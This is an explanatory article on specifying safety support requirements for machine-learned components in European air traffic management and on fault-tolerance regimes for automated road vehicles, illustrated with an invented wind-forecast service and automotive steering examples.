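# Specifying safety support requirements for learned components in dependable systems

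## What a safety support requirement is

A safety support requirement is a requirement placed on parts of a system to keep a service behaving as specified, where other people's safety depends on that service. Many such requirements specify what one part must do when another fails by stopping, slowing down or giving a wrong answer. The term comes from European air traffic management, where organisations that supply weather, navigation or flight-planning services must show that, after a change to their systems, the service will behave only as they have specified. Some of those systems may soon contain components that learn from data, which raises the question of what to require of a component whose behaviour nobody wrote down.

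An invented example shows the idea. Suppose a weather company sends wind forecasts to air traffic controllers, and one part of its system is a model fitted to years of past weather. Among the company's requirements are these two:

- Deliver a forecast every ten minutes.
- If the learned part gives no result within 30 seconds, send the last valid forecast, marked with its age.

The ten-minute rule is an ordinary functional requirement, since it states what the customers get. The 30-second rule is a safety support requirement because of its purpose, not its wording. It also describes a function, with a trigger and an output, and a programmer would code both rules in much the same way. If the company deleted the ten-minute rule and sent forecasts when it liked, controllers would notice the same morning, but nobody would notice the loss of the 30-second rule until the learned part stalled. Even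 two requirements with identical wording can differ in purpose. A 30-second limit that the company sets to save on computing costs is an ordinary requirement, but the same limit is a safety support requirement if the company sets it so that controllers always have a wind figure.

Official usage is wider than this. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, gives examples in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATM/ANS.OR* (2017). For equipment, they cover the complete behaviour of every part that a change affects, including its functions, accuracy, timing and capacity. If the weather company were replacing the part that produces its forecasts, the ten-minute rule would count as well. *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (Krastev, 2021), a draft assessment for EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation,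 also follows the wide usage. Five of its 18 safety support requirements concern normal operation, including a capacity of up to 100 requests per second. The narrow usage still makes it easier to see why the category exists.

### The service and the system behind it

The word "support" reflects a division of labour. Controllers, not weather companies, keep aircraft apart. Whether a late forecast is dangerous depends on what controllers were using it for, which the weather company cannot see. EASA therefore lets only air traffic services providers, the organisations that control or advise aircraft, carry out a safety assessment. Other providers carry out a safety support assessment, which has the more modest aim of showing that the changed service behaves only as specified in a specified context. They record the argument and its evidence in a safety support case. The European Commission's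 *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017), the law behind EASA's guidance, places weather providers in this group.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a service as a system's behaviour as its users perceive it. It also distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure happens when the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. In the invented case, a programming mistake that slowly fills the memory is the fault, the stalled model is the error, and a forecast that does not arrive is the failure. Many errors never cause a failure, and the 30-second rule is meant to prevent the stalled model from causing one.

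The functional system delivers the service. The European Commission defines it as a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment, including hardware and software, that performs a function in air traffic management. Because the system includes people and procedures, a safety support requirement can apply to them. EASA's examples for people include response times, acceptable workload and resilience to distraction. The weather company could leave its software unchanged and require the forecaster on duty to send the old forecast by hand within two minutes. That would also be a safety support requirement, though probably a worse one during a night shift.

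The service specification states what the service delivers, how well, and in which conditions. In draft guidance tied to its Opinion 03/2014, EASA treats it as a black-box description, which covers behaviour at the interface with the user but not internal workings. The same draft distinguishes a requirement, something people need or want, from a specification, a precise claim about what a thing is and does. The weather company might claim to deliver wind speed and direction at ten heights every ten minutes, with speeds within ten knots of what aircraft later measure. It would also have to specify the context in which the claim holds, such as a particular region and a minimum number of working weather stations.

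A degraded mode is a reduced level of service. Krastev attributes it to equipment that breaks down or malfunctions, too few staff, or procedures that no longer suffice in an abnormal situation. If a malfunction changes the service in any way, EASA wants the specification to describe the changed behaviour. For example, if the company has specified only fresh forecasts, an old forecast departs from the specification, even if its age is clearly shown. If the company has written "during a stall, users receive the last valid forecast with its age", the same message is specified behaviour and controllers can plan for it. Krastev also counts a total interruption as a degraded mode, whereas Avižienis and colleagues describe a degraded mode as one that still offers a subset of the needed services.

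An analyst can find the ways a service can degrade by working through a list of departures from intended behaviour. EASA's list includes "less than", "later than", "part of" and "other than". "Later than" gives the overdue forecast. "Part of" might give a forecast without its upper heights, and "other than" might give yesterday's winds labelled with today's date.

The invented requirement does not yet meet EASA's standard, which is that each requirement should be a correct, complete and unambiguous statement of the behaviour wanted. It sets no maximum age, so a forecast several days old would satisfy it. It does not define "valid", and it does not specify what the system should do in the minutes after a restart, when it may hold no earlier forecast. Even after the company fixes these gaps, a larger one remains. The requirement applies only when the learned part returns no forecast, so the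 system would still accept a wrong forecast that arrives in five seconds.

### Availability, reliability and integrity

People use three measures to describe a service's performance: availability, reliability and service integrity. Krastev defines availability as the probability that a service behaves as specified in a given time interval, under stated conditions in a normal operational environment. Reliability is the probability that it does so without failure for a stated period. Avižienis and colleagues define availability as readiness for correct service and reliability as continuity of correct service. Krastev defines service integrity as the overall completeness, accuracy and consistency of the output over a specified period.

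A service can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose three companies run the invented forecast service for a 30-day month, in which 4,320 forecasts are due.

Company A's system breaks down once, at noon on day 10, and takes 72 hours to repair, so the company loses 432 forecasts. But the service is running at the start of 27 days of the month, and it runs without a break on 26 of them. Company B's server crashes every afternoon and loses one forecast each time, 30 in all. Company C never misses a forecast, but one in twenty of its forecasts has the wind direction reversed.

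| Company | Availability: forecasts that arrived | Reliability: days begun in service that passed without a break | Integrity: delivered forecasts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| B | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 95% |

A buyer who looked only at availability would choose company C, and the buyer's controllers would receive 216 forecasts with the wind reversed in a month. The 30-second rule would suit company B, whose users would see a slightly old forecast once a day instead of none. It would do little for A, because a three-day-old wind forecast is nearly worthless. It would do nothing for C, because C's learned part always returns a forecast.

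The table departs from Krastev's definitions of availability and reliability, which both require the service to behave as specified. A forecast with the wind reversed hardly does that. Under a literal reading, company C is only 95% available, and its reliability is zero if its wrong forecasts fall on every day of the month. The criteria that Krastev proposes for monitoring the real service do distinguish availability, reliability and integrity. They count hours of unplanned interruption for availability, the number of such interruptions for reliability, and reported and investigated cases of incorrect output for integrity, normally over a rolling twelve months. This is workable, but the integrity figure omits wrong outputs that nobody reports.

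### Three meanings of integrity

The word "integrity" causes more confusion than the other two, because engineers in neighbouring fields use it for different things.

Integrity in Krastev's sense concerns a service's output. Company C's reversed winds are therefore an integrity problem, whatever their cause.

Avižienis and colleagues define integrity as the absence of improper system alterations, where "improper" means "unauthorised" in questions of security. An intruder who edits the stored model violates integrity, even if the forecasts stay correct by luck. Company C can have perfect integrity with a model that was wrong from the start, provided it is exactly the one its engineers installed. A checksum, a short number computed from a file, can reveal later changes to the model but not errors it already had when it was installed.

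The third meaning comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. Carrone (2016) quotes its definitions in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, a paper on protecting particle accelerators. Safety integrity is the likelihood that a safety-related system performs its required safety functions satisfactorily, under all stated conditions and within a stated period. This is closer to what Krastev would call reliability. A safety integrity level is one of four grades of safety integrity. Carrone explains it as a target probability of dangerous failure for a defined safety function. The level applies to a function, such as stopping a machine when someone opens its guard, so it makes little sense to ask for the level of a wind forecast before naming the function whose failure would be dangerous.

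These levels are harder to interpret for software. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can estimate, while software faults are mistakes in specification or design that are present from the start. Carrone concludes that nobody can measure a software failure probability directly, so the level instead sets how rigorous the development process must be. A high level then indicates how carefully people worked, but does not measure how often the output is right.

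In European air traffic law, the European Commission's definition of data quality lists integrity alongside accuracy and completeness, whereas Krastev's definition of integrity includes both. Integrity in the Commission's list presumably means something closer to the absence of alteration. From here on, "service integrity" always has Krastev's meaning, and safety integrity levels are referred to by their full name.

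### What a learned component changes

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from hand-written rules. The module in Krastev's assessment, for example, uses data from past flights to predict how fast an aircraft will climb or descend. The existing software takes these rates from a fixed table of aircraft performance, and the appeal of the learned module is better accuracy. Three properties make learned components difficult to write requirements for.

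First, the fitted model has no complete written specification. The company can specify the service, for example by promising wind speeds within ten knots, but it cannot write down which wind the model should give for every pattern of pressure and temperature that the stations might report. If it could, it would not have needed to fit a model. This is hard to reconcile with the usual method. EASA expects a provider to argue that the system as built has no additional, unspecified behaviour, and to do so by dividing the system into parts small enough to test against their own requirements. A fitted model cannot be divided that way, because nobody can state what any one of its thousands of internal numbers is supposed to do. Krastev instead requires a general property, that the component have "correct generalisation capabilities". This means that it performs well on flights outside its training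 data, and the provider must check this with real flight plans before operation. The requirement is sensible, but a sample of flight plans can support it only statistically.

A learned component can also be wrong without any fault signal. A clock can reveal that a model has stalled, but a model that reverses the wind still returns a number in the usual format at the usual time, and nothing inside the computer has broken. Carrone's distinction between detected and undetected failures matters here because a system can move to a safe state only after something has detected the trouble. Ordinary programs produce silent errors too, so the difference is one of degree, but an engineer can at least compare an ordinary program's output with the written rule. Two of Krastev's requirements address this problem. The component must return an error code "in case it is able to detect an incorrect prediction",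 and the program that receives its predictions must have its own means of detecting wrong ones. The second requirement is necessary because the first applies only when the component can detect its own error.

One flaw in a learned component can also cause many errors at once. The same model makes every forecast, so if its training data contained few strong easterly winds, it may get the forecast wrong for every place and height on the day such a wind arrives. A spare copy of the model does not help, because it has the same flaw. The clearest example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which involved no machine learning. It flew on 4 June 1996 with two inertial reference systems, units that measure a rocket's attitude and movement, and the two had identical hardware and software. As Carrone recounts, the software tried to convert a number too large for the space reserved for it. The standby unit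 shut down, and within a fraction of a second the active unit did the same for the same reason. The rocket veered off its path and broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence. Systems with non-identical backups are less vulnerable to this, so a useful fallback for a learned component is one that works differently, such as Krastev's fixed performance table.

This exposes another weakness in the invented requirement. The last valid forecast came from the same learned part. It is a reasonable substitute when that part stops producing forecasts, but if the part has been wrong about easterlies for hours, the stored forecast is wrong about them too.

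Krastev's analysis also classifies failures by how far they spread. A failure that affects one or a few flight paths counts against integrity, and one that affects several, many or all of them counts against availability. The analysis therefore depends heavily on an assumption in the same document that consecutive wrong predictions for different flights cannot occur "by design". Krastev justifies this by saying that testing during development will find any such pattern and that the developers will then improve the model. Testing may well find the common patterns, but it is much less clear that it would find the rare ones, so "cannot occur" is a strong claim.

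### Other names for the same need

EASA uses "safety support requirement" as a formal term in the means of compliance and guidance it publishes with the European air traffic rules. Elsewhere, engineers write much the same kind of requirement under other names. Avižienis and colleagues would class the 30-second rule as fault tolerance, which means avoiding service failures in the presence of faults. Under IEC 61508, as Carrone describes it, a "safety requirement" consists of a function and a safety integrity level. Car makers speak of fail-operational and fail-degraded functions, which keep working, fully or in part, after a fault.

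These terms are not exact synonyms. An engineer who applies IEC 61508 starts from the hazards of a machine and works out how far each risk must be reduced. The weather company cannot start there, because the aircraft, the controllers and the possible collision all lie outside its system. Instead, it has a specification, and the controllers who rely on its forecasts must make their own safety case assuming that the specification is true.

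## How European air traffic rules created the safety support assessment, 2001 to 2023

The safety support assessment grew out of an older rule about accident risk, EUROCONTROL's *ESARR 4* (2001). The rule required organisations to identify hazards, assess the risks and reduce them where necessary whenever they planned or introduced a change to the air traffic management system. It took a quantitative approach and covered people, procedures, hardware and software over the system's whole life, but not changes to organisation and management.

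The scheme for classifying risks stayed incomplete because safety data were missing, and individual countries had to work out their own numbers from past incidents. *Air traffic management accident risk, part 2*, a critique of the requirement, argued that the claims made for the requirement's methods lacked sound evidence from real hazard analysis. It also found that it was unclear who was responsible for safety.

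Responsibility is a particular problem for suppliers. Suppose the invented weather company finds that one forecast in 10,000 has a badly wrong wind. The resulting accident risk also depends on at least two other things, how often a controller acts on the wrong wind and how often nothing else catches the mistake. Both may be high if controllers use the forecast to space aircraft on final approach and have no other wind reading. If they only glance at it when a shift begins, the first is close to zero. The risk could differ by a factor of thousands between these two uses with the same error rate, and the company cannot work out the difference from its own records.

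EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Commission Regulation (EU) XXXX/XXX*, a draft that preceded the current rules, discusses the case of a company that broadcasts navigation signals. The company may not know which aircraft are using its signal, and it cannot control how they use it or what other services they receive. It could write a generic safety case, but EASA thought this was unlikely to be directly relevant because aircraft carry such different equipment.

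### Two assessments with different claims

The European Commission dealt with this in Regulation 2017/373 by requiring the two groups of providers to prove different things. Most of the regulation has applied since 2 January 2020, when it replaced the 2011 rules that had carried ESARR 4 into EU law. Air traffic services providers make a safety assessment, while providers of weather, navigation, communication, surveillance, aeronautical data and traffic flow management make a safety support assessment. Krastev's document on a learned climb and descent module is therefore a safety support case.

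In its guidance on management systems (ATM/ANS.OR.B.005), EASA treats air traffic services providers differently from other providers because only they have managerial control over functions that directly affect a flight's safety. Other providers instead manage their service's performance, including its accuracy, timeliness and availability, under what amounts to a quality policy. If a weather provider serves pilots directly, with no controller in between, the pilots are responsible for using the service safely.

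The two assessments have the same scope in law, almost word for word. They differ in what the provider has to show:

| | Safety assessment | Safety support assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | Air traffic services providers | All other service providers |
| Main claim | The change meets its safety criteria and will go on meeting them | The service behaves only as specified and will go on doing so |
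| Hazards and risks | The provider identifies, analyses and, if necessary, mitigates them | The provider checks behaviour against the specification |
| Monitoring | Shows that the safety criteria still hold | Shows that the specification still holds |

Under its criteria, the air traffic services provider must predict that the system will be as safe after the change as before it, or argue that later improvements will offset a temporary loss of safety or that a permanent loss has other benefits. A criterion can be a quantitative level of risk or "another measure that relates to safety risk", so the European Commission no longer requires numbers, which may not be available. The weather company has no such criteria to meet. It has to show only that what it has written about its forecasts is true, not that the forecasts are safe enough.

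Some organisations do both jobs. If an air traffic services provider changes a radar that only its own controllers use, a safety assessment is enough. If the neighbouring country's controllers also receive the radar data, EASA expects a safety support assessment as well, because the change affects users outside the organisation.

### ATM/ANS.OR.C.005, point by point

Rule ATM/ANS.OR.C.005 creates the safety support assessment. Under point (a)(1), the assessment must cover the equipment, procedures and people that change, and their interactions with the rest of the functional system and with the context in which the change will operate. It must also cover planned degraded modes and the change's life cycle from definition to operation.

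EASA describes a procedure for finding the full scope. The provider starts with the components that will change and adds those whose behaviour they might affect. It then looks for indirect effects, which arise through new interactions or the shared context, and repeats the search for every component it has added, until there are no more to add.

Suppose the weather company replaces its learned part with a larger model. The program that formats the forecasts is an obvious addition to the scope. The larger model also uses more memory on the server it shares with the program that stores the last valid forecast, so that program may now respond slowly. The company's 30-second fallback depends on the stored forecast, so the fallback is also in scope, even though nobody has changed it.

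The assessment also has to cover the changeover period. EASA notes that training for a new system can alter how people use the old one before the new one arrives, for example by leading controllers to expect alerts in a different form. A provider may then have to treat the training as a stage of the change and assess its effects.

The central claim, in point (a)(2), is that the service behaves "only as specified in the specified context" and will continue to do so. The provider must give assurance of this, with sufficient confidence, through a complete, documented and valid argument, which the European Commission defines as a claim that a body of evidence supports through inferences.

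The word "only" in that wording makes the job harder, because the specification has to include behaviour that no standard requires. EASA mentions degraded modes, features added for a competitive edge and behaviour that a customer has requested. The assessment would hardly be practical without the words "in the specified context", which limit what has to be shown. If the weather company specifies its service for the Alps, it does not have to show how its forecasts behave over the Atlantic.

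But the specification of the context must be complete and free of contradictions, and someone must be able to observe or measure, at least indirectly, whether the context holds. It could be "at least 40 weather stations reporting", for example, but not "normal weather". The range in which a learned component is reliable depends on what its training data contained, which may be hard to express as something an operator can check on a given day.

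Point (b)(1) requires the provider to verify that the assessment matches the scope, that the service behaves only as specified, and that its behaviour complies with the regulation's other requirements and does not contradict them. The last phrase covers extra behaviour that undermines required behaviour. For example, the company could add an hourly bulletin that breaks no rule itself but is so popular that the traffic it causes delays the ten-minute forecasts.

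Under point (b)(2), the provider must specify monitoring criteria. EASA wants these criteria to show whether the assumptions in the safety support case still hold. It also wants the provider to choose them so that the service is behaving as specified as long as the monitored properties stay within bounds. The useful properties to monitor are often inside the system. Suppose the company runs two servers, each down 1% of the time, and either one can carry the service. If they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time, which is less than an hour a year. A year of monitoring the service might reveal no outages, but each server would be down for about 88 hours, which is enough to measure. The calculation fails if the servers share a power supply, so the company should also watch for simultaneous failures. Wrong forecasts have no equally convenient indicator, because the company learns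 of them only when somebody measures the real wind.

If monitoring reveals a shortfall, the provider has to find out whether the fault lies in the system or in the argument. It then has to change the system or, if the argument is at fault, replace the argument with a valid one unless changing the system is more feasible.

A national authority oversees most providers. Providers notify the authority of their changes, and it normally decides from the notification which arguments to review. If it chooses to review the argument for a change, that change cannot enter service until the authority approves the argument.

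### What the guidance adds on safety support requirements

The term "safety support requirement" appears only in the non-binding means of compliance and guidance that accompany ATM/ANS.OR.C.005, not in the rule itself. A provider can use a different means of compliance if the authority approves it first. EASA defines safety support requirements as characteristics or items of the functional system that ensure the system operates as specified.

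Their main justification is that, according to EASA, almost all systems are too complicated to verify with acceptable confidence at their interface with the outside world. The provider therefore splits the system into parts, gives each part requirements, and verifies the parts.

This produces layers. The top layer is the behaviour the provider wants at the interface, such as a forecast every ten minutes with wind speeds within ten knots. One layer down, the company might require the forecasting subsystem to finish within four minutes of receiving the station data. Further down, it might require a timer to report a stall after 30 seconds. The top layer starts as requirements and becomes the specification once the company has verified the system.

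Verification runs in the other direction, with engineers testing the lowest elements directly and then combining them into larger parts. They cannot test the larger parts fully, so they add other verification techniques. The reasoning is that if every part meets its requirements, the system will behave as specified. This holds only if the requirements are complete and correct, and if engineers verified each part under conditions that match those in which it will work. EASA accepts that some parts will need to be broken down further than others before they are small enough to verify.

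The evidence must also come from known versions of the components. The safety support case is valid only while the system stays as the case describes it. Retraining a model every month produces a new version each time, and evidence about the old version does not automatically apply to the new one.

Ready-made parts need extra care because they may have functions the provider does not want. EASA expects the provider to identify all of a part's possible behaviours. The provider may then need further requirements to keep unwanted functions from being triggered or to limit their effects. Identifying every behaviour is feasible for a database program with a manual, but much less feasible for a bought-in trained model, because nobody has a list of what such a model might do.

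The provider defines degraded modes, where they are necessary, when it examines how components interact under failure. This examination must also cover failures in services that the system receives, such as a lost feed of station data. A failure needs no degraded mode if it does not degrade the service or does not matter in the context of use. The loss of a spare still counts as a change in a component's behaviour, even if the output looks the same, because reliability has fallen and the component will have signalled the loss. EASA also counts design errors and faulty installation among the causes of failure, which is useful for learned components because they typically fail without any equipment breaking.

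Weather providers have a further restriction on what they may send in a degraded mode. When their management system shows that information does not meet its stated requirements, including its period of validity, and automatic correction is not appropriate, EASA says they should withhold it unless they validate it with the originator. If the weather company states that a forecast is valid for 30 minutes, its fallback should not keep sending the last forecast for an hour, even if it clearly marks the forecast's age.

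### Software assurance levels and the 2019 decision

A software assurance level determines how rigorous the evidence about a piece of software must be. In 2017 EASA wrote only that such levels "can be helpful" in building up enough evidence. This left a gap, because the European Commission was then repealing Regulation 482/2008, the earlier law on software safety assurance in air traffic management.

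The agency's Decision 2019/022/R made the expectations more specific. When a change includes new or modified software, the provider should have documented software assurance processes. These should produce evidence that the software behaves as intended, with a degree of confidence that matches how critical its application is. The evidence should show, among other things, that the software requirements are correct and traceable, that no software function harms safety, and that the software's timing, accuracy, capacity and robustness meet the requirements. A provider that uses assurance levels should also check them against operational experience.

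The decision brings back a little of the original difficulty, because how critical a wind forecast is depends on how controllers use it, and the weather company cannot determine that alone. It presumably has to ask its users or assume the most demanding use it can foresee. As with safety integrity levels, a high grade does not measure how often a fitted model is right.

### What the 2023 equipment rules moved

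Manufacturers had some formal duties before 2023. Under Regulation 552/2004, the organisation responsible for designing equipment signed a declaration that the equipment conformed to the rules or was suitable for use, and the service provider then verified the assembled system.

Commission Delegated Regulation 2023/1768 replaced this with three routes, depending on what the equipment does. Equipment that supports communication between controllers and pilots, or that helps controllers separate aircraft and prevent collisions, needs a certificate from the agency. Much of the equipment that sends and receives communication, navigation and surveillance data needs a declaration of design compliance from an approved design organisation. Other equipment needs only a statement of compliance, which the service provider issues unless an approved design organisation does so.

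For the more critical equipment, the manufacturer now has to demonstrate that the design meets the technical specifications. Much less of this responsibility has shifted to manufacturers for weather forecasting and traffic flow management, where a statement of compliance is the usual route. None of the three routes replaces the safety support assessment, because a certificate covers the equipment as designed, while ATM/ANS.OR.C.005 concerns the service that equipment, people and procedures deliver together in a particular context. A certified radio, for example, could still give poor coverage if the provider installed it behind a hill.

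### When a user relies on more than the specification

The weakness of dividing the work this way is that a user may depend on something the supplier never promised. Suppose the weather company specifies wind speeds accurate to within ten knots, but for years its errors stay below four. An air traffic services provider looks at the records and builds a tool for spacing arriving aircraft that allows for errors of up to five knots. The company then installs a new model whose errors sometimes reach eight. The service still behaves as specified and the safety support case is still valid, but the errors can now exceed what the spacing tool allows for.

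The procedure for passing changes along a chain of services might not catch this. In an example from the draft guidance, a navigation data provider supplies a navigation provider, which supplies an air traffic services provider. If the data provider's service changes, the navigation provider receives the new specification and assesses the effect on its own service. If that service changes too, the air traffic services provider does the same. But EASA requires no further action from the next provider when the safety support case shows that the service is unchanged, and the promise "within ten knots" is still true with the new model.

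Learned components probably make such cases more common. Retraining can change the conditions under which a model makes errors without changing its overall error rate. A model that made errors on scattered days might, after retraining, make them all on days with strong easterly winds, when every aircraft in the arrival queue is affected at once.

The main legal protection is a duty to agree on assumptions. Providers must inform other providers affected by a change and work out with them which assumptions and risk mitigations concern more than one of them. The European Commission then allows them to use only the agreed and aligned versions in their arguments. The five-knot figure in the wind example is such an assumption. If the air traffic services provider had raised it, the company would have had to promise five knots or refuse, and either would have been better than no answer. Where several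 providers change their systems as part of one larger change, EASA also expects an overarching argument that the complete change is safe.

The draft guidance gives the example of a weather provider that decides to automate its observations and reports at airports to save money. The controllers need retraining on how accurate the automatic observations are, how to interpret them and what to do when a sensor fails. EASA therefore requires the air traffic services provider to carry out a safety assessment, possibly with the airport operator involved.

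Contracts can make the agreed figures binding. Providers must set up formal interfaces with one another, and EASA suggests service level agreements as one form, which could include measures to reduce a risk. EASA thinks it "quite likely" that air traffic services providers have contracts that specify the performance they need and require timely warning when it changes, but it does not present this as a duty. The European Commission's rules do require air navigation and flow management providers that use another provider's services to make sure their agreements allocate liability. This may encourage care, but it mainly determines who pays after something goes wrong.

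When a provider contracts out part of its own certified activities, however, it keeps ultimate responsibility for the service and must oversee any contractor that has no certificate of its own. If an air traffic services provider with a weather certificate hired an uncertified firm to run its forecasting model, the provider would still be responsible for the firm's specification.

Airlines and other users outside the regulation do not have to take part in the coordination. If one declines, EASA allows the provider to make the assumption itself and support it with evidence, add further protective measures, or reduce or cancel the change. The provider can also ask the authority to help persuade the airline. A supplier that does not know all its users can publish its planned changes, for example on a website, but it cannot be sure that the right people will read them.

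This works only for dependencies that somebody has noticed. The five-knot allowance might be a number in a configuration file, chosen by an engineer who has since left. EASA acknowledges that dependencies can be subtle and gives the example of a new data link that could increase pilots' workload. That leads to more conflicts for controllers to resolve, and so to more messages on the communication service that was changed. Two precautions would help in the wind example. The weather company could specify how its errors cluster as well as how large they can get. The air traffic services provider could compare the forecasts with measured winds itself and raise an alarm when errors exceed five knots, since its own safety assessment already has to include monitoring criteria.

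## How road vehicles came to need functions that keep working after a fault, 2011 to 2026

For a long time, car makers could let a driver-assistance function switch itself off when it developed a fault. If the camera behind a lane-keeping function failed, the function shut down and a warning lamp came on. The driver was already holding the wheel and watching the road, and could keep steering without it. But when a car drives itself while the person inside reads or sleeps, switching the function off leaves nobody driving. Some functions then have to keep working after a fault, at least until the car has stopped or someone has taken over.

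### How the safety standard counted on the driver

SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. At Level 4 the system needs no driver within its operational design domain, the stated conditions it is designed for.

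ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, first appeared in 2011 and adapts IEC 61508 to cars. Analysts using it rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure, meaning how likely the situation is to arise (E1 to E4), and controllability, from "simply controllable" (C1) to "difficult to control or uncontrollable" (C3). The three ratings give an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, or "QM", for quality management, meaning that the event needs no such level. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table of combinations, which amounts to adding the three digits. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

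Suppose an automatic steering function cuts out on a motorway. A crash there could kill people (S3), and motorway driving is common (E4). If the driver has both hands on the wheel and can easily correct the car's course (C1), the total is 8 and the level is B. With the same electronics and the same fault, a sleeping driver (C3) raises the total to 10 and the level to D.

The assumption of a ready driver is already questionable at Level 2. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm analysed a hands-off steering function that switches on by mistake on a road it cannot handle. They graded the safety goal QM and required no safe state, because the driver remains responsible for the car. They then analysed the same function under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function is not good enough for the situation. They found a hazard rated S2 and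 C2, which called for further assessment, and traced one possible cause to a learning problem in the perception software.

The paper assumes that the remaining risk is too high, so its example shows how a grade can hide a hazard but not how often this happens. The grade also depends on exposure as well as on the driver. With S2 and C2, the total stays below 7 only if exposure is E1 or E2, so the same function would get level A if drivers met the situation often enough for E3.

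### What the 2018 edition added on availability

The first edition of ISO 26262 was written with steering, braking and airbag systems in mind. According to *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), it offered no clear method for cases in which safety depends on a function staying available. The second edition, from 2018, added guidance on fault tolerance. Its guidelines volume, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (ISO, 2018), has a chapter on "safety-related availability requirements". The chapter's topics include preventing hazardous events after a fault, operation after the system has reacted, and the vehicle states in which a function's availability matters for safety. A steering motor, for example, has to stay available at 100 km/h but not in a parked car.

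The guidelines also deal with two time limits. The fault tolerant time interval is the time between a fault and the earliest hazardous event it could cause if nothing intervened. Suppose a steering motor sticks while pushing left, and the car would leave its lane 0.4 seconds later. If the system takes 0.1 seconds to detect the fault, it has 0.3 seconds left to cut off the faulty motor and steer with another.

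The emergency operation tolerant time interval limits how long the car may then keep driving in its emergency state. A limit is necessary because the second motor can fail too. If such a motor failed once in 10,000 hours on average, the risk of losing the steering would be about 1 in 60,000 over ten minutes of driving on it alone, and about 1 in 330 over thirty hours, perhaps a month's use. Stopping within ten minutes is therefore a safety requirement in its own right, even if the car still steers normally.

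Wood and colleagues thought that the second edition had closed only some of the gaps. Car makers also reuse many existing parts, which engineers designed to switch off when they fail. A new system built from these parts has to keep working when one of them switches off.

A more important limit for learned components is that the standard covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, as its vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), states. It largely excludes cases where a learned component overlooks a pedestrian while the hardware works normally. ISO 21448 covers such cases, but Wood and colleagues point out that its 2019 version applied only to Levels 1 and 2.

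### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers had names for the different ways of coping with a fault, but they did not agree on what the names meant. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) lists 22 publications on automated driving that use such terms without defining them. Some definitions of "fail-operational" require the system to keep its full function, while others require only enough function to reach a safe state. A car maker that orders "fail-operational steering" could therefore receive steering that, after a fault, works normally for the rest of the trip or only long enough to reach the hard shoulder.

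Stolte and colleagues propose definitions based on three questions about a system with a given combination of faults: whether it is still in a safe state, meaning one without unreasonable risk; whether it still provides its specified function; and whether its available performance is at least its nominal performance, the level expected of a fault-free system.

In their steering example, two electronically controlled electric motors, A and B, together move the steering rack. Suppose the car needs up to 100 units of torque, and a fault makes motor A's protection cut its torque to zero.

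| Regime | Definition | The steering system after motor A's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Safe, function continues, performance at least nominal | Motor B can deliver all 100 units |
| Fail-degraded | Safe, function continues, performance below nominal | Motor B can deliver 60 units, which is enough to steer safely |
| Fail-safe | Safe, function stops in a defined condition | The car is parked, and the system refuses to let it drive off |
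| Fail-unsafe | No safe state | Motor B cannot control the moving car |

The torque figures and the parked car are not in the published example, which applies "fail-safe" to motor A itself. Motor A stops pushing and doesn't resist movement, which is safe only because motor B can still steer. A part can therefore be fail-safe while the system around it is fail-degraded, and a requirement should specify whether it applies to the part or the system.

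The regimes also apply to particular combinations of faults, not to a system as a whole. Car engineers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time, which gives a system with 20 possible faults 20 cases to examine. If faults can occur together, there are more than a million combinations, and a single dangerous one makes it false to call the whole system "fail-operational". Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet tried the definitions in series production, and that it may not be practical to divide a complex system's problems into separate, countable faults.

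That difficulty is worse for learned components. The definitions are based on the assumptions that the specification is sufficient, that engineers have fully considered the technology's limits, and that a system without faults can stay safe. If a perception model misses a pedestrian because its training data contained few people in dark coats, the system is still "operational" under these definitions while it drives towards the pedestrian, unless someone counts the gap in the data as a fault.

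### Deriving capabilities from dependability

*Safety First for Automated Driving*, a guide to Level 3 and Level 4 systems, starts from a wider set of causes. Authors from eleven companies, including BMW, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu, based it on twelve principles from public authorities and consumer associations. Under one of these principles, if a safety-related part becomes unavailable, the system must compensate, reach a safe state and leave the driver enough time to take over.

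The principles are too general to build from, so Wood and colleagues considered them alongside three domains of dependability. Functional safety covers faults, the safety of the intended functionality covers functions that perform inadequately even without a fault, and cybersecurity covers attacks. From these they derived 13 capabilities and checked each one against the principles.

| Fail-safe capabilities | Fail-degraded capabilities |
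|---|---|
| FS_1: determine the car's location | FD_1: keep the car controllable for its operator |
| FS_2: perceive relevant objects nearby | FD_2: detect when degraded performance is not available |
| FS_3: predict what those objects will do | FD_3: change modes safely and keep the operator aware of the mode |
| FS_4: plan a collision-free and lawful course | FD_4: react to insufficient performance and other failures |
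| FS_5: carry out the plan | FD_5: reduce performance when a failure occurs |
| FS_6: communicate with other road users | FD_6: drive in the degraded mode within its limits |
| FS_7: determine whether normal performance is missing | |

The system may stop a fail-safe capability because its loss matters little or because the fail-degraded capabilities cover it. The system must keep the fail-degraded capabilities running at a certain level until it can safely switch off.

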